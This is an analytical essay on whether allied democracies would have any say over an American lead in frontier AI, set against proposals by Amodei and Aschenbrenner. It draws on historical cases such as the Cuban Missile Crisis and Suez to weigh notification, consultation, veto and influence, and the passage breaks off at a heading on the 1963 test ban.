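# Whether allied democracies would have a say over an AI advantage held by the United States

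## The idea of an AI lead held by democracies together

A small number of companies build frontier models, the most capable AI models at any given time. The best known companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American, although Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, has its head office in London. Frontier models write software, find flaws in other people's software and help with scientific research, which makes them useful to armies and intelligence services as well as businesses.

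Since about 2024 several writers on AI and national security have argued that a lead in this technology is safer with democracies than with autocracies. They usually describe the holder of the lead in the plural: "democracies", "the free world", "democratic allies". A convenient name for what they have in mind is the democratic bloc, meaning the United States and allied democracies spoken of as if they held the lead together. What exists so far is a US-held AI advantage: a lead in the most capable systems, whose development, release and use American companies and the American government decide. A Dutch or Japanese citizen belongs to the bloc but can't vote for anyone who controls the advantage. Perhaps allied governments can make up for that on their citizens' behalf. That depends on what kind of say they have, and "a say" can mean anything from a phone call afterwards to a veto. (Whether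 allied citizens have a moral claim to one is a further question.)

### What the proposals offer allies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out the best-known version of this idea in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. He expects AI to improve health and reduce poverty more or less by its nature, but he sees no such tendency towards democracy or peace, since AI also makes propaganda and surveillance easier. He therefore wants democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives. He proposes an "entente strategy", a name taken from a RAND paper that was then forthcoming. A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking machines. It would then use AI to gain military superiority (the stick) and offer a share in AI's benefits (the carrot) to a widening circle of countries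 that support its strategy. Eventually its adversaries would be isolated and accept the same bargain.

Amodei writes that the plan needs close cooperation between AI companies and democratic governments, and "extraordinarily wise decisions about the balance between carrot and stick". He doesn't explain who in the coalition decides when to use the stick, or what happens if members disagree. Nearly all of the AI companies are based in the United States. A country that joins later receives benefits in exchange for supporting a strategy others have already settled.

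His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is more detailed. Members of his "global coalition" would share chips and chip-making equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would align their safety rules, speed up the spread of AI's economic benefits, defend one another with AI and against it, refuse to use AI for repression, and cooperate if AI causes mass unemployment. He compares a nation with powerful AI facing one without it, or even one three years behind, to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. He has China and other autocracies in mind, but the comparison applies equally to an ally with no frontier model of its own, which would depend on the leading country staying friendly.

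The essay's only statement about authority is that each nation would keep "full authority over its own affairs". This protects the Dutch, because no coalition majority could overrule them at home. It also leaves the United States with full authority over American models, since Amodei never suggests that they are anything other than an American affair. New members would have to meet "the coalition's standards", but he proposes no body to write them. He more clearly has the United States acting first on export controls. He praises two bills pending in Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, and adds that allied democracies "need to consider similar measures".

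Amodei tells readers that he is writing mainly about American policy, and leaving out a procedure for joint decisions doesn't mean that his essay rejects one. Still, the essay gives benefits and protection a bullet point each and joint decisions none. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, described an alliance of like-minded democracies walling themselves off from autocracies. That is a fair description of how the alliance would separate itself from autocracies, but it leaves open who would make decisions within the alliance.

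In *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) is more open about who would lead. He expects the American government to take charge of superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that such systems would bring a decisive military advantage, and that a lead of two years instead of two months would leave time to make them safe. In his account, the lead belongs to "an American-led coalition of democracies", but the United States must use it to enforce safety norms on everyone else. The chapter mostly describes the allies as winning or losing along with America.

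In a later chapter, *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner gives allied democracies a larger role. He imagines a tight inner alliance that includes Britain for DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for their place in the chip supply chain, and NATO and other core allies for their industry. He writes that one of its merits would be "helpful checks and balances on wielding the power of superintelligence". A wider group of countries, including some non-democracies, would get peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody will use superintelligence to attack them, and would give up building their own.

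His model for the inner alliance is the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their work on the atomic bomb. The text at Atomic Archive opens with a promise never to use the weapon against each other, and the second article bars its use against third parties without each other's consent. This gave each country a veto, which none of the other proposals comes close to doing. But the agreement is a discouraging precedent. According to a State Department record, Robert Lovett, who had been under secretary of state in 1947, recalled that Senators Vandenberg and Hickenlooper, on the congressional committee for atomic energy, were "very disturbed" that America needed British consent and pressed to have the requirement removed. American negotiators made that a main aim of new talks, which led to the arrangement that replaced the Quebec Agreement in January 1948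 and ended Britain's veto after less than four and a half years.

Aschenbrenner also wants the computing clusters built in the United States, so a partner's veto under his plan would depend on America keeping its word. This has not yet been tested. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the forecasts against events up to May 2026 and found that the laboratories had not merged and democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition.

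In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the entente strategy fails on its own terms because AI as capable as humans is closer than the means to control it. He concludes that both sides in the race with China lose if either finishes, and in *The Hopium Wars* he calls it a "suicide race". His objection is to the race itself, so it would hold even if every ally had a veto.

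### Who decides on an American frontier model

For most purposes the company decides what to train, when to release it, to whom and on what terms. In June 2026 Amodei was still asking for a law that would require outside testing of the largest models and let the government block releases that posed unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research. The existing laws he cited, in California, New York and Illinois, were transparency laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Some companies have added checks of their own, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. A Dutch citizen can be a customer of such a company, or a shareholder if it is listed, but has no vote in it as a citizen.

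The executive branch matters most where the use is military or secret. The president commands the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, and federal departments control exports. Amodei credits the Trump administration with an executive order that moved "incrementally" towards a larger government role. Aschenbrenner expects that role to become much larger, perhaps through a joint venture of AI laboratories, cloud companies and the state, rather like defence contracting. Only American citizens vote for president. Foreigners can comment on draft rules when American agencies invite public responses, but intelligence operations have no such process. Allied governments can raise these operations through their diplomats, so in practice an ally's say is exercised between governments.

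Congress could require licences, forbid certain uses or refuse funding. But it is slow, and Amodei complains that in the several years a law can take, AI may go from a toy to the equivalent of a country of geniuses. Congress also may not know what is happening. Aschenbrenner points out that neither Congress nor the vice president knew about the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and he wants the Senate to confirm the key officials this time. Citizens of allied countries such as the Netherlands can write to a senator, but the senator has no electoral reason to reply because they cannot vote in American elections.

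Courts act after somebody sues. They can stop an official who exceeds the law, but they don't choose which AI systems to build or where to use them. Foreigners can bring some cases in American courts, but they need an injury that American law recognises. The Supreme Court restated in 2020, in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society*, that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution. People also can't sue over an operation they never learn about.

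Both men worry about unchecked power and look to institutions of this kind to limit it. Amodei thinks AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either companies or governments, and he suggests giving judges or a legal review panel an off switch for autonomous weapons. He would accept fully autonomous weapons against foreign adversaries but ban their domestic use, because he sees no justification for using them against Americans. Citizens of allied countries fall into neither group. Amodei would have every coalition member adopt similar safeguards, but these would protect Dutch citizens, for example, only from their own government and wouldn't let them constrain the American one.

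### Levels of say

Suppose American military hackers want an AI system to break into the network of a ransomware gang outside NATO. To hide the attack's origin, the system would send it through rented servers in a data centre near Amsterdam. Dutch firms use the same machines, and if the gang strikes back, it will probably strike there first. If the US government doesn't tell the Dutch government, neither that government nor Dutch voters will have a say in the attack, and they may never find out about it.

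Notification means that an ally hears of a decision after others have made it. For example, an American official might call the Dutch defence ministry the evening before an operation. The Dutch can then warn the data centre, put their own defenders on alert and complain, which makes the call much more useful than one a week after the operation. But the operation goes ahead whatever they say. Dutch voters gain nothing directly, because the call is almost certainly secret. If it leaks, they can punish their ministers for keeping quiet about an operation the ministers did not choose.

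With consultation, the official calls earlier, while the decision can still change, and asks for a view. The Dutch might answer that a hospital keeps its records on those servers and request another route. The Americans may agree or carry on as planned, since the decision is still theirs. Outsiders can find it hard to tell consultation from notification, because a government that has made up its mind can still ask. One test is whether anything, such as the route, the date or the target, was still undecided when the official asked. If the voter hears about the consultation, she can hold her ministers to account for the advice they gave, though they can truthfully reply that the Americans made the choice.

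Requiring consent gives the Dutch government a veto, whether the requirement is legal or practical. If a treaty requires Dutch agreement but an operator in Maryland can reach the servers without help, the veto holds only as long as the United States respects the treaty. If the operation needs a Dutch engineer to open a connection, the Dutch can refuse by doing nothing. The voter now elects the people who can stop the operation, and a party could campaign on refusing every such request. She still won't hear of this particular request in time, and her government may agree to something most voters would have rejected.

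Joint control would give allies a share in the decision itself, either by voting in a common body or because each holds something the use requires, such as half of a digital key without which the AI system won't start. With only a veto over Dutch servers, the Dutch have no part in choosing the target, and no say at all if the planners move the route to Frankfurt. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* describes a project that might provide joint control, in which several governments sponsor and "meaningfully" oversee the building of AI that can do essentially all economically useful work. How much control each ally had would depend on the voting rules. If the body decided by majority, the Dutch could be outvoted, and the attack would then run through Amsterdam over their objection, which a veto would have prevented. The voter helps to choose only one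 of the governments in that body, so she has a small share in the decision.

Access is permission to test or use a model, which is different from having a say over it. An American company might let the Dutch cyber security agency use the same model that the hackers are using. The agency's staff could then find and fix weak points in the Amsterdam servers, and voters might get safer networks, but neither the agency nor the voters would have a say in what the Americans do with that model. The disputes of 2026 over allies' use of American frontier models were about this kind of access.

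An ally has influence when the decision comes out differently because of what the ally wants, whatever its formal rights. The American planners might drop the Amsterdam route before they call anyone, because they expect a row in the Dutch parliament and need Dutch help with something else. The Dutch government then has influence without even being notified, and the voter has some too, since her anger is part of what the planners want to avoid. An ally can also be consulted regularly for years without changing the operation at all. Influence is the hardest of these things to observe from outside, because planners who quietly drop a route leave little evidence.

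## Being told and being consulted: the Cuban Missile Crisis

The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 is far better documented than most secret decisions, because President Kennedy taped many of his meetings and officials in several capitals wrote down what they told each other. The Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba that could reach most of the United States. Kennedy's response risked a war that would have killed Europeans and Canadians too, and his advisers thought any Soviet retaliation might well come in Berlin or Turkey. The allies therefore had an enormous stake in what the United States decided.

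### Who heard what, and when

An American spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October, and Kennedy learned of them on the morning of the 16th. For most of the following week he and a small group of advisers, the ExComm, argued over whether to bomb the missiles, invade the island or blockade it. Sherman Kent, a CIA officer who helped to brief the allies afterwards, writes in *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962* (1972) that practically nobody in the allied governments knew what was going on. The Americans meant to hide their discovery from the Soviet Union until Kennedy was ready to act, and then to tell the allies of his plan shortly before the Soviet Union heard of it.

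Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state whom Kennedy had called in for advice, had recommended something similar. In a 1964 interview, available from the National Security Archive, he recalled writing that "we could not really consult our allies in advance" and so should warn them as early as possible, in an impressive way. He suggested sending the vice president but eventually went himself.

The dates and times below come from Kent's article, his report on the trip in the State Department's *Memorandum for the record, November 14*, and historian Jocelyn Ghent's *Canada, the United States, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

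| Date | Who | What they heard |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October | Kennedy and his advisers | The Soviet Union is putting missiles in Cuba |
| 19 October | British intelligence officials visiting Washington; Macmillan, through his ambassador | A formal CIA briefing; a warning that a crisis is close |
| 21 October | Harold Macmillan, British prime minister | Kennedy must decide alone but will consult closely from now on |
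| 22 October, about 11½ hours before Kennedy's speech | Macmillan | The evidence, from the American ambassador and a CIA officer |
| 7 hours before | Charles de Gaulle, French president | The blockade decision and the evidence |
| 5 hours before | Konrad Adenauer, West German chancellor | The same |
| 2 hours before | John Diefenbaker, Canadian prime minister; the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body | The same, but the Council sees no photographs |
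| 22 October, 7 pm in Washington | The public | Kennedy's televised speech |

Macmillan had the most warning, but the leader of the opposition, Hugh Gaitskell, told the Americans that the prime minister was still annoyed at hearing so little beforehand. At his briefing, Macmillan wondered aloud whether it would have been better to show Khrushchev the evidence privately and give him an ultimatum. This was serious advice, but Kennedy had settled on the blockade two days earlier. Macmillan had more say after the speech, when Kennedy made the first of many telephone calls to him. These calls were much closer to consultation because Kennedy had not yet decided how to enforce the blockade or what to offer Khrushchev.

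The smaller allies got only Acheson's visit to the North Atlantic Council at ten that night. The Belgian representative, André de Staercke, had heard on the radio that NATO's American commander, General Norstad, had put all NATO forces on alert on his own. He asked whether the Council did not exist for such matters, and his Dutch colleague added that even small powers should be consulted. An American general then read out Norstad's actual message, which only urged vigilance, and both men withdrew their complaints. Neither seems to have complained about the blockade, though nobody had consulted them on it. The Dutch representative asked Acheson what the Americans wanted the allies to do, and Acheson replied that as a private citizen he had no suggestions. The meeting broke up after de Staercke noticed that he had twenty minutes left to warn his government about the speech.

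### De Gaulle's question

There are two main accounts of Acheson's meeting with de Gaulle. In Acheson's own, de Gaulle read Kennedy's letter and immediately asked whether Acheson had come to inform him of a decision or to consult him about one. Acheson said he had come to inform him, but added that the decision left room for a lot of allied advice, since a blockade leads to a clash only if a ship tries to cross it.

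The French record, the Wilson Center's *Meeting between General Charles de Gaulle and Dean Acheson, Elysee Palace, Paris* (1962), has no such opening exchange. De Gaulle says near the end that he appreciates Kennedy's message even though it is "a notification and not a consultation", because Kennedy has already decided. The substance of the exchange is therefore well documented, but its question-and-answer form depends on Acheson's memory some eighteen months later.

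The accounts also differ on how warmly de Gaulle responded. Acheson recalled him promising that France would support Kennedy in every way and agreeing that the Soviet Union probably wouldn't retaliate. In the French record, de Gaulle says that France cannot object, since a country under threat may defend itself, and that he expects a Soviet reaction, most likely in Berlin.

By Acheson's account, de Gaulle also asked what Kennedy would do if the Soviet Union respected the blockade but left the missiles in place. This was the most important open question, and nobody in Washington had told Acheson the answer. He thought it unwise to admit this, so he said that the United States would tighten the blockade and stop oil tankers. If de Gaulle had offered advice on the next step, he would have been responding to an answer that Acheson had improvised.

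### Canada and the alert

After the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961, Diefenbaker had asked for assurances that he would hear of any further drastic action there. In October 1962 he got about two hours' notice. He obtained one change to the draft speech. He objected to unflattering words about the Soviet foreign minister, and Kennedy's envoy, Livingston Merchant, telephoned Washington and had them taken out.

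After the speech, the Americans made a much larger request through military channels. Their forces had gone to DEFCON 3, two levels above peacetime readiness, and they wanted the Canadian units in NORAD, the two countries' joint air defence command, to do the same. The president and the prime minister had an informal understanding that they were to consult each other before such a step, but Kennedy had not consulted Diefenbaker. The defence minister, Douglas Harkness, expected Diefenbaker's approval to be a formality, but Diefenbaker wanted the Cabinet to discuss the request first.

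Harkness then ordered the alert without permission, leaving out steps that the public and the prime minister would notice, such as recalling men from leave. On its own initiative, the navy prepared to sail. It then tracked Soviet submarines, which freed American ships to move south to the blockade. *Exceptional Circumstances* (Whitby, 2022), the Canadian forces' own history of these operations, describes near-seamless cooperation with the Americans. It also reports that someone senior later had most of the operational records destroyed.

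Meanwhile the Cabinet met three times in two days and couldn't agree. Ghent, who interviewed nearly all the surviving ministers, found that some sided with Harkness, others shared Diefenbaker's fear of provoking the Soviet Union, and about half were undecided. At first the undecided leaned towards Diefenbaker because they resented the lack of consultation. One minister said he had been "boiling", while others would have settled for a token gesture. Formal permission for the alert was delayed while the debate went on, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cuban Missile Crisis*.

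The Americans may have been only partly to blame for this delay. Gladman and Archambault (2010), in *Confronting the 'Essence of Decision'*, a study for Canada's defence department, blame Canada's own leaders and procedures, and argue that the military chiefs could have raised readiness without asking the Cabinet. The Diefenbaker Canada Centre suggests that animosity between Diefenbaker and Kennedy may have played a part. Diefenbaker also led a minority government and had reason to worry that an alert would bring American nuclear-armed aircraft to Canadian bases. He would probably have hesitated even after a polite call from Kennedy. But most of the undecided ministers accepted Harkness's view within days, and an earlier conversation might have saved that time.

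Macmillan also refused an alert, and his refusal held. When Norstad told him that Washington was pressing for a NATO alert, he answered that Britain would "not repeat not agree" at that stage. Norstad, an American general, agreed with him and reported the next day that he had persuaded Washington. Apart from some air force precautions, British forces waited for Macmillan's order. Canadian forces were so closely tied to American ones that they went on alert while their prime minister was still refusing.

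### The missiles in Turkey

The settlement that ended the crisis covered weapons on allied soil. In the late 1950s NATO had unanimously approved the deployment of American medium-range missiles in Europe, but according to Bernstein's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, most members refused to take any and only Italy and Turkey accepted. Under an agreement of October 1959, Turkey would own fifteen Jupiter missiles and the United States would own their nuclear warheads, so both governments would have to agree to a launch.

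By 20 October, two days before the allied leaders' briefings, the American defence official Paul Nitze had instructions to study the problems of withdrawing the missiles from Italy and Turkey. Unredacted (2012), a blog on government secrecy, found the assignment in a passage the Pentagon had cut from notes of a White House meeting.

On 27 October Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States remove its Jupiters from Turkey in return for the withdrawal of the Soviet missiles from Cuba. That evening the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to Dobrynin's cable to Moscow, which became public in the 1990s, Robert Kennedy promised that the Jupiters would be gone in four or five months. He insisted that the president could not say so, because NATO had formally approved the deployment and a public decision by the president alone would tear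 the alliance apart. He also claimed that only two or three other people in Washington knew. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, later put the number at nine, counting the president. The rest of the ExComm and the Turkish and Italian governments did not know about the promise.

Kennedy began to deny the deal as soon as Khrushchev accepted it. According to The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up*, he told former president Truman in a telephone call on 28 October that "we rejected that". A day later Dobrynin gave Robert Kennedy a private letter in which Khrushchev tried to confirm the arrangement. According to the National Security Archive's version of the article, Robert Kennedy returned the letter and said that the United States would keep its promise but would have no written record of it.

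American officials then had to persuade Italy and Turkey to give up the missiles without telling them why. They argued that the Jupiters were obsolete, which was true, and that Polaris submarines in the Mediterranean would do the job better. Italy had agreed by late January 1963, but Turkey took longer. *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, by Burr and Nuti, reports that Turkey's defence minister warned that removal would damage confidence in the United States and depress morale. The second part of the study (Burr and Nuti, 2023) adds that the Turkish military needed special incentives to cooperate. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, reported that almost everyone in Italy's leadership believed the Americans and the Soviets had made a deal. The US Air Force dismantled the missiles in April 1963 under the name Operation Pot Pie, and the National Security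 Archive (2023) notes that even the operation's leaders knew nothing of the secret agreement.

Turkey formally consented to the removal of the missiles, but the United States had promised this to Moscow before asking. The only thing left to negotiate was what Turkey would get in return. If the Turkish government had known about the promise, it might have agreed anyway, or it might have held out for much more.

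Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir *Thirteen Days* (1969) described the talk with Dobrynin but denied that there had been a bargain. Bundy described the promise in a 1988 book. In 1989 Theodore Sorensen, who had edited the memoir, admitted that he had removed Robert Kennedy's more explicit account. Turkish voters therefore waited about a quarter of a century for confirmation. According to the National Security Archive (2014), the Pentagon was still withholding references to the missiles in Turkey 26 years after Bundy's book.

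### Allied interests without allies

Thomas Risse-Kappen, a political scientist, reads the crisis quite differently in *Cooperation among Democracies* (1995). He accepts that Kennedy consulted his allies very little. But he argues that Kennedy and his advisers treated the safety of Berlin and Turkey and the survival of NATO as American interests, so that allied concerns shaped their reasoning although no ally was present. (This is one case in his wider argument that democratic allies influence each other through shared norms.)

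There is good evidence for this. Berlin comes up repeatedly on Kennedy's tapes. Acheson told de Gaulle that Kennedy had decided against an air strike partly because it would have exposed America's European allies to a high risk of reprisals. Acheson had reason to stress this risk because he wanted de Gaulle's support, and he had himself favoured the air strike. But Kennedy also dwelt on the danger to Berlin in his own letter to de Gaulle.

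The Jupiter decision fits Risse-Kappen's reading only in part. Most European governments would surely have preferred a trade to a war, and Turkey, a likely target, had a strong interest in avoiding war. But the Turkish government wanted to keep the missiles, and Washington knew it. Turkish objections had helped dissuade Kennedy's administration from cancelling the deployment in 1961. In 1962 Kennedy promised to remove the missiles anyway. He kept the promise secret because he feared how the allies would react, and the secrecy left Turkey unable to object.

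Advice from the British ambassador, David Ormsby-Gore, is better evidence of influence, because he gave it while the matter was still open and Kennedy changed his mind. *Thirteen Days* describes him suggesting, on the evening of 23 October, that the navy intercept Soviet ships 500 miles from Cuba instead of 800, to give Khrushchev more time to turn them back. Kennedy agreed and telephoned the order to his defence secretary. The order may not have changed anything at sea. Graham Allison argued in *Essence of Decision* (1971), from the positions of ships, that the navy never moved the line. Ormsby-Gore was also a close friend of Kennedy's, an advantage that the Belgian and Dutch representatives in Paris did not have.

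Risse-Kappen's reading therefore works best where the allies wanted what Washington already wanted for them. When an ally disagreed, as Turkey did, Kennedy's concern for its interests could not replace consulting it, because nobody in the room could tell him that he had misjudged those interests.

### The nuclear alert of October 1973

Eleven years later, during the Yom Kippur War between Israel and a coalition led by Egypt and Syria, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Nixon that the Soviet Union might on its own send forces to the Middle East. That night, 24 to 25 October 1973, a small group of officials led by Kissinger, by then secretary of state, put American forces around the world on DEFCON 3. Nixon was asleep by most accounts. Kissinger telephoned the British ambassador after the group had decided.

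The alert covered NORAD, which included Canadian forces. Ghent notes that the Americans neither consulted nor informed Canada's political leaders, and that the defence minister learned of the alert some hours after it had begun. Canada therefore had less warning than in 1962. This time it got the rules changed. Under the NORAD agreement renegotiated in 1975, Canadian forces would no longer go on alert at American command. Canada could now refuse to take part in an alert, but it still could not stop the United States from calling one.

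### Reasons for leaving allies out

Speed explains much of what happened in 1973, when the Americans acted within hours, but little of what happened in 1962, when Kennedy deliberated for days. Canadian officials had accepted long before that an emergency might leave no time to talk. Gladman and Archambault quote the ambassador in Washington saying so about alerts in 1957. Some uses of AI would leave even less time. A system that defends a network against an automated attack may have to respond in seconds, and an ally could then have a say only in the rules agreed beforehand. But planning a cyber operation can take weeks or months, as can deciding who may use a new model, which is enough time to consult allies.

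Kent's main stated reason for not telling allies sooner in 1962 was the need to keep the secret from the adversary. It was a good reason, since Kennedy wanted to announce his response before Khrushchev knew that he had been found out. It may be an even better reason when an AI finds flaws in software, because a target that learns of a flaw can repair it and make the operation worthless, while a blockade can still work after the other side hears of it. The reason is much weaker when a company is about to release a model to the public.

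The fear of leaks is a narrower concern, about whom to trust with a secret. The Americans briefed British intelligence officials three days before the speech, apparently without harm, and gave the North Atlantic Council a late briefing with no photographs. Leaks are therefore a reason to tell few people, but those few can include allies. An ally also doesn't need the most sensitive material to give useful advice. In the imagined attack through Amsterdam, the Dutch could point out that the servers hold the hospital's records without seeing the AI model.

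Kennedy most likely hid the Jupiter promise from Turkey because he feared dissent. He can't have been trying to keep it secret from the Soviet Union, which was the other party to the deal. He was protecting NATO's unity and his own standing at home from the reaction if people found out. The same motive could arise in any decision about AI that an ally might oppose, even when there is time to consult the ally and no danger in doing so. An American official who expects the Dutch to refuse can easily disguise that motive by telling colleagues that the operation is too secret to share, and the Dutch can't question this because they don't know the operation exists.

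## Whether allies change American decisions

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy asked his allies for very little advice, but he worried about Berlin throughout. Whether that worry counts as allied influence depends partly on what one accepts as evidence.

### How influence can be shown

A claim that an ally had influence is a claim about causes. The political scientist Jack Nagel similarly defined power in *The Descriptive Analysis of Power* (1975) as a causal link between somebody's preferences and the outcome. Showing such a link for an American decision requires knowing what Washington intended before the ally spoke up, what the ally wanted, what Washington then did, and whether something else explains the change. Ruling out other causes is usually the hardest part, because an ally is seldom alone in objecting, and pressure from Congress, the Pentagon or the stock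 market may favor the same change at the same time.

Agreement between the United States and its allies does not by itself prove that the allies influenced American policy, so counting matching policies can overstate their influence. On 14 April 2021, President Biden announced that American troops would leave Afghanistan, and on the same day every NATO member agreed to leave too, although several had wanted to stay.

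Researchers can just as easily miss real influence, as when planners quietly drop an idea because they expect an ally to object. Carl Friedrich, another political scientist, called this the rule of anticipated reactions. Archives hold many more objections that allies made, including those that failed, than objections that planners anticipated, so a simple count would make allies look weaker than they are. But anyone can claim that an ally had silent influence, and the claim is very hard to refute. The best evidence is a private discussion in which an American official gives the ally's likely reaction as the reason for rejecting an option. Even that isn't conclusive, because an official who dislikes a plan on other grounds can use "the allies won't stand for it" as a convenient argument.

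### Why a strong state might listen

Risse-Kappen extends his reading of the Cuban crisis to the whole Cold War, and argues that the West European and Canadian allies had more influence on American foreign policy than most analysts assume. His 1996 essay, reprinted in *Domestic Politics and Norm Diffusion in International Relations* (2017) under his later name, Thomas Risse, explains how this works. Democracies settle disputes at home by argument and compromise, and their officials deal the same way with governments they recognise as similar. They come to see consultation as a duty, so an American official considers allied views while he is still working out what he wants, and an ally who feels ignored can appeal to that duty. A democracy is not supposed to threaten another with its greater wealth or military strength, though it can plead trouble with its own parliament.

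Officials in different allied governments also work together to shape policy. Risse traces much of the initiative for NATO to the British Foreign Office, which worked with like-minded American and Canadian officials, and later French ones, to turn a general fear of the Soviet Union into a firm American commitment. If he is right, allies helped shape a major American decision when the United States had other options, including separate deals with selected countries.

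G. John Ikenberry reaches a similar conclusion in *After Victory* (2001) but relies less on shared values. He argues that a country that has just won a great war agrees to limit itself as part of a bargain. The leading state works through institutions that restrain its use of power and give weaker states regular "voice opportunities", meaning chances to be heard before it acts. In return, they accept its leadership instead of resisting it, so it doesn't have to compel them. The openness of the American government helps, since a foreign diplomat who gets nowhere at the State Department can try the Pentagon or a senator. But the bargain holds only while the United States thinks it worth keeping, and even then allies have no vote on American decisions.

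Realists, who explain foreign policy mainly by the power and security of states, are sceptical that allies change American decisions. Kenneth Waltz, whom Risse quotes, thought a superpower found its allies' contributions useful but not indispensable, and so would make policy by its own calculations. On this view, the stronger state gives way when it cares little about the matter or needs help with it. Some realists add that it will cooperate more when the common threat is severe, when it fears its partners may desert it, or when they hold something that matters for the issue.

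Risse rightly complains that realists can explain anything, since they can cite Washington's reputation when it listens to its allies in a crisis and its survival when it ignores them. But his own theory is nearly as flexible. He expects governments to break the rules sometimes, and when one does and then makes excuses, he counts the excuses as evidence that the rules are real. Since almost any single case can fit either theory, it is better to compare several.

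### Korea, December 1950

On 30 November 1950, as Chinese armies drove American and allied troops south through Korea, President Truman told reporters that use of the atomic bomb had always been under "active consideration". Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington within days. He wanted Truman to promise to consult Britain before using the bomb, and he wanted negotiations with China.

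According to the American diplomat Philip Jessup, in *Memorandum for the Record*, Truman promised Attlee on 7 December that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing. Truman refused, saying that if a man's word was no good, writing it down would not improve it. His officials had advised him beforehand to make no commitment that restricted the United States, and by the next day they had talked him out of this one. The joint statement expressed Truman's hope that he would never need the bomb. It offered only to keep the prime minister informed, according to the staff study in FRUS (1952), the State Department's published collection of its papers.

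The American commitment had changed overnight from consultation to notification. American officials then asked the British to delete Truman's original words from their minutes. The British kept the words in their own files but removed them from the copy they sent to Washington. The University of Toronto Libraries' *13 December 1950*, a page on Canada's copy of the papers, describes the subsequent quarrel over "inform" and "consult", which drew in the Canadians. Attlee told the House of Commons that he was fully satisfied, but the New Zealand Press Association's *Use of Atom Bomb* reported that neither MPs nor the leading London newspapers were. Another *Memorandum of Conversation* by Jessup records the British foreign secretary still asking for consultation in September 1951.

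Truman never used the bomb in Korea, and many people in Britain gave Attlee the credit. But the briefing paper for the talks shows that Truman had not authorised its use and that his officials blamed the press for suggesting he was about to. American officials also had their own reasons for keeping the war small. Jessup's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that on the first day of the talks Dean Acheson, then secretary of state, said the United States must avoid putting an army into China or drawing in the Soviet air force through all-out bombing. Attlee made no progress on negotiations with China. Acheson warned the British that if allies caused a surrender in Asia, American voters would turn against helping Europe, so some of the strongest pressure in the talks came from the American side. Time's *Agreeing to Disagree* concluded that neither leader had persuaded the other.

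Risse makes the broader claim that the duty to consult restrained the United States throughout the Korean War, helping to confine the fighting to Korea, keep it non-nuclear and bring about the armistice. That may be true of later decisions, but in December 1950 Attlee was asking Truman not to do something Truman had no plan to do.

### Suez and the misreading of friends

In July 1956 Egypt's president, Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal. Britain and France wanted it back, by force if necessary, and wanted Nasser gone. President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted a negotiated settlement without war. Both sides explained their views repeatedly for three months, and neither changed its position. Then Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to attack Egypt, which gave them an excuse to occupy the canal. Eisenhower responded with financial pressure when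 Britain badly needed American help with the pound and with oil, and the invasion collapsed.

Risse thinks the realist explanation, that the stronger side won, is incomplete, because Eisenhower could have condemned his allies at the United Nations and done nothing more. He argues that the deception made the difference. Dulles told the French ambassador that it was the blackest day in many years and asked how they could ever restore trust, while the British ambassador reported, "We have now passed the point when we are talking to friends." The anger was clearly real, but Eisenhower had other reasons to stop the invasion quickly. Soviet troops were crushing an uprising in Hungary at the same time, and he could hardly denounce them while tolerating an attack on Egypt. He would probably have used some pressure even on allies who had been honest with him.

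In *Alliance Politics* (1970), Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who had advised Kennedy, examines why the British expected Eisenhower to tolerate their intervention at Suez. He argues that close allies misread each other because each assumes it knows the other well. A government is a group of officials, each absorbed in contests with colleagues and rivals at home. Allied officials notice the words that suit them and miss the contest that produced those words. Harold Macmillan, then Britain's finance minister, visited Eisenhower in September 1956 and came home sure that the president would go along. The British ambassador, who was also in the room, was amazed that the two men had hardly discussed Suez.

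Neustadt's other case, which Kennedy asked him to investigate, ended better for Britain. In late 1962 the United States decided to cancel Skybolt, a missile Britain was relying on to keep its nuclear bombers useful. The American defence secretary waited for the British to ask for a substitute, while his British counterpart waited for the Americans to offer one, and each took the other's silence for bad faith. Macmillan, by now prime minister, met Kennedy in the Bahamas that December and persuaded him that the British government might fall without Polaris, a better missile. Kennedy agreed to supply it, although many American officials disliked the idea of an independent British deterrent. Britain couldn't save Skybolt, which the Americans thought a waste of money, but it changed what they offered in its place.

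Risse also points to the repair of relations after Suez. NATO's members agreed in December 1956 to consult each other earlier and on more subjects, and in 1958 Congress let Britain have nuclear information it had requested for years. But the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had given Congress a strong reason, apart from Suez, to pool research with an ally. France drew the opposite lesson from Suez and left NATO's military command in 1966.

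### The 1963 test ban

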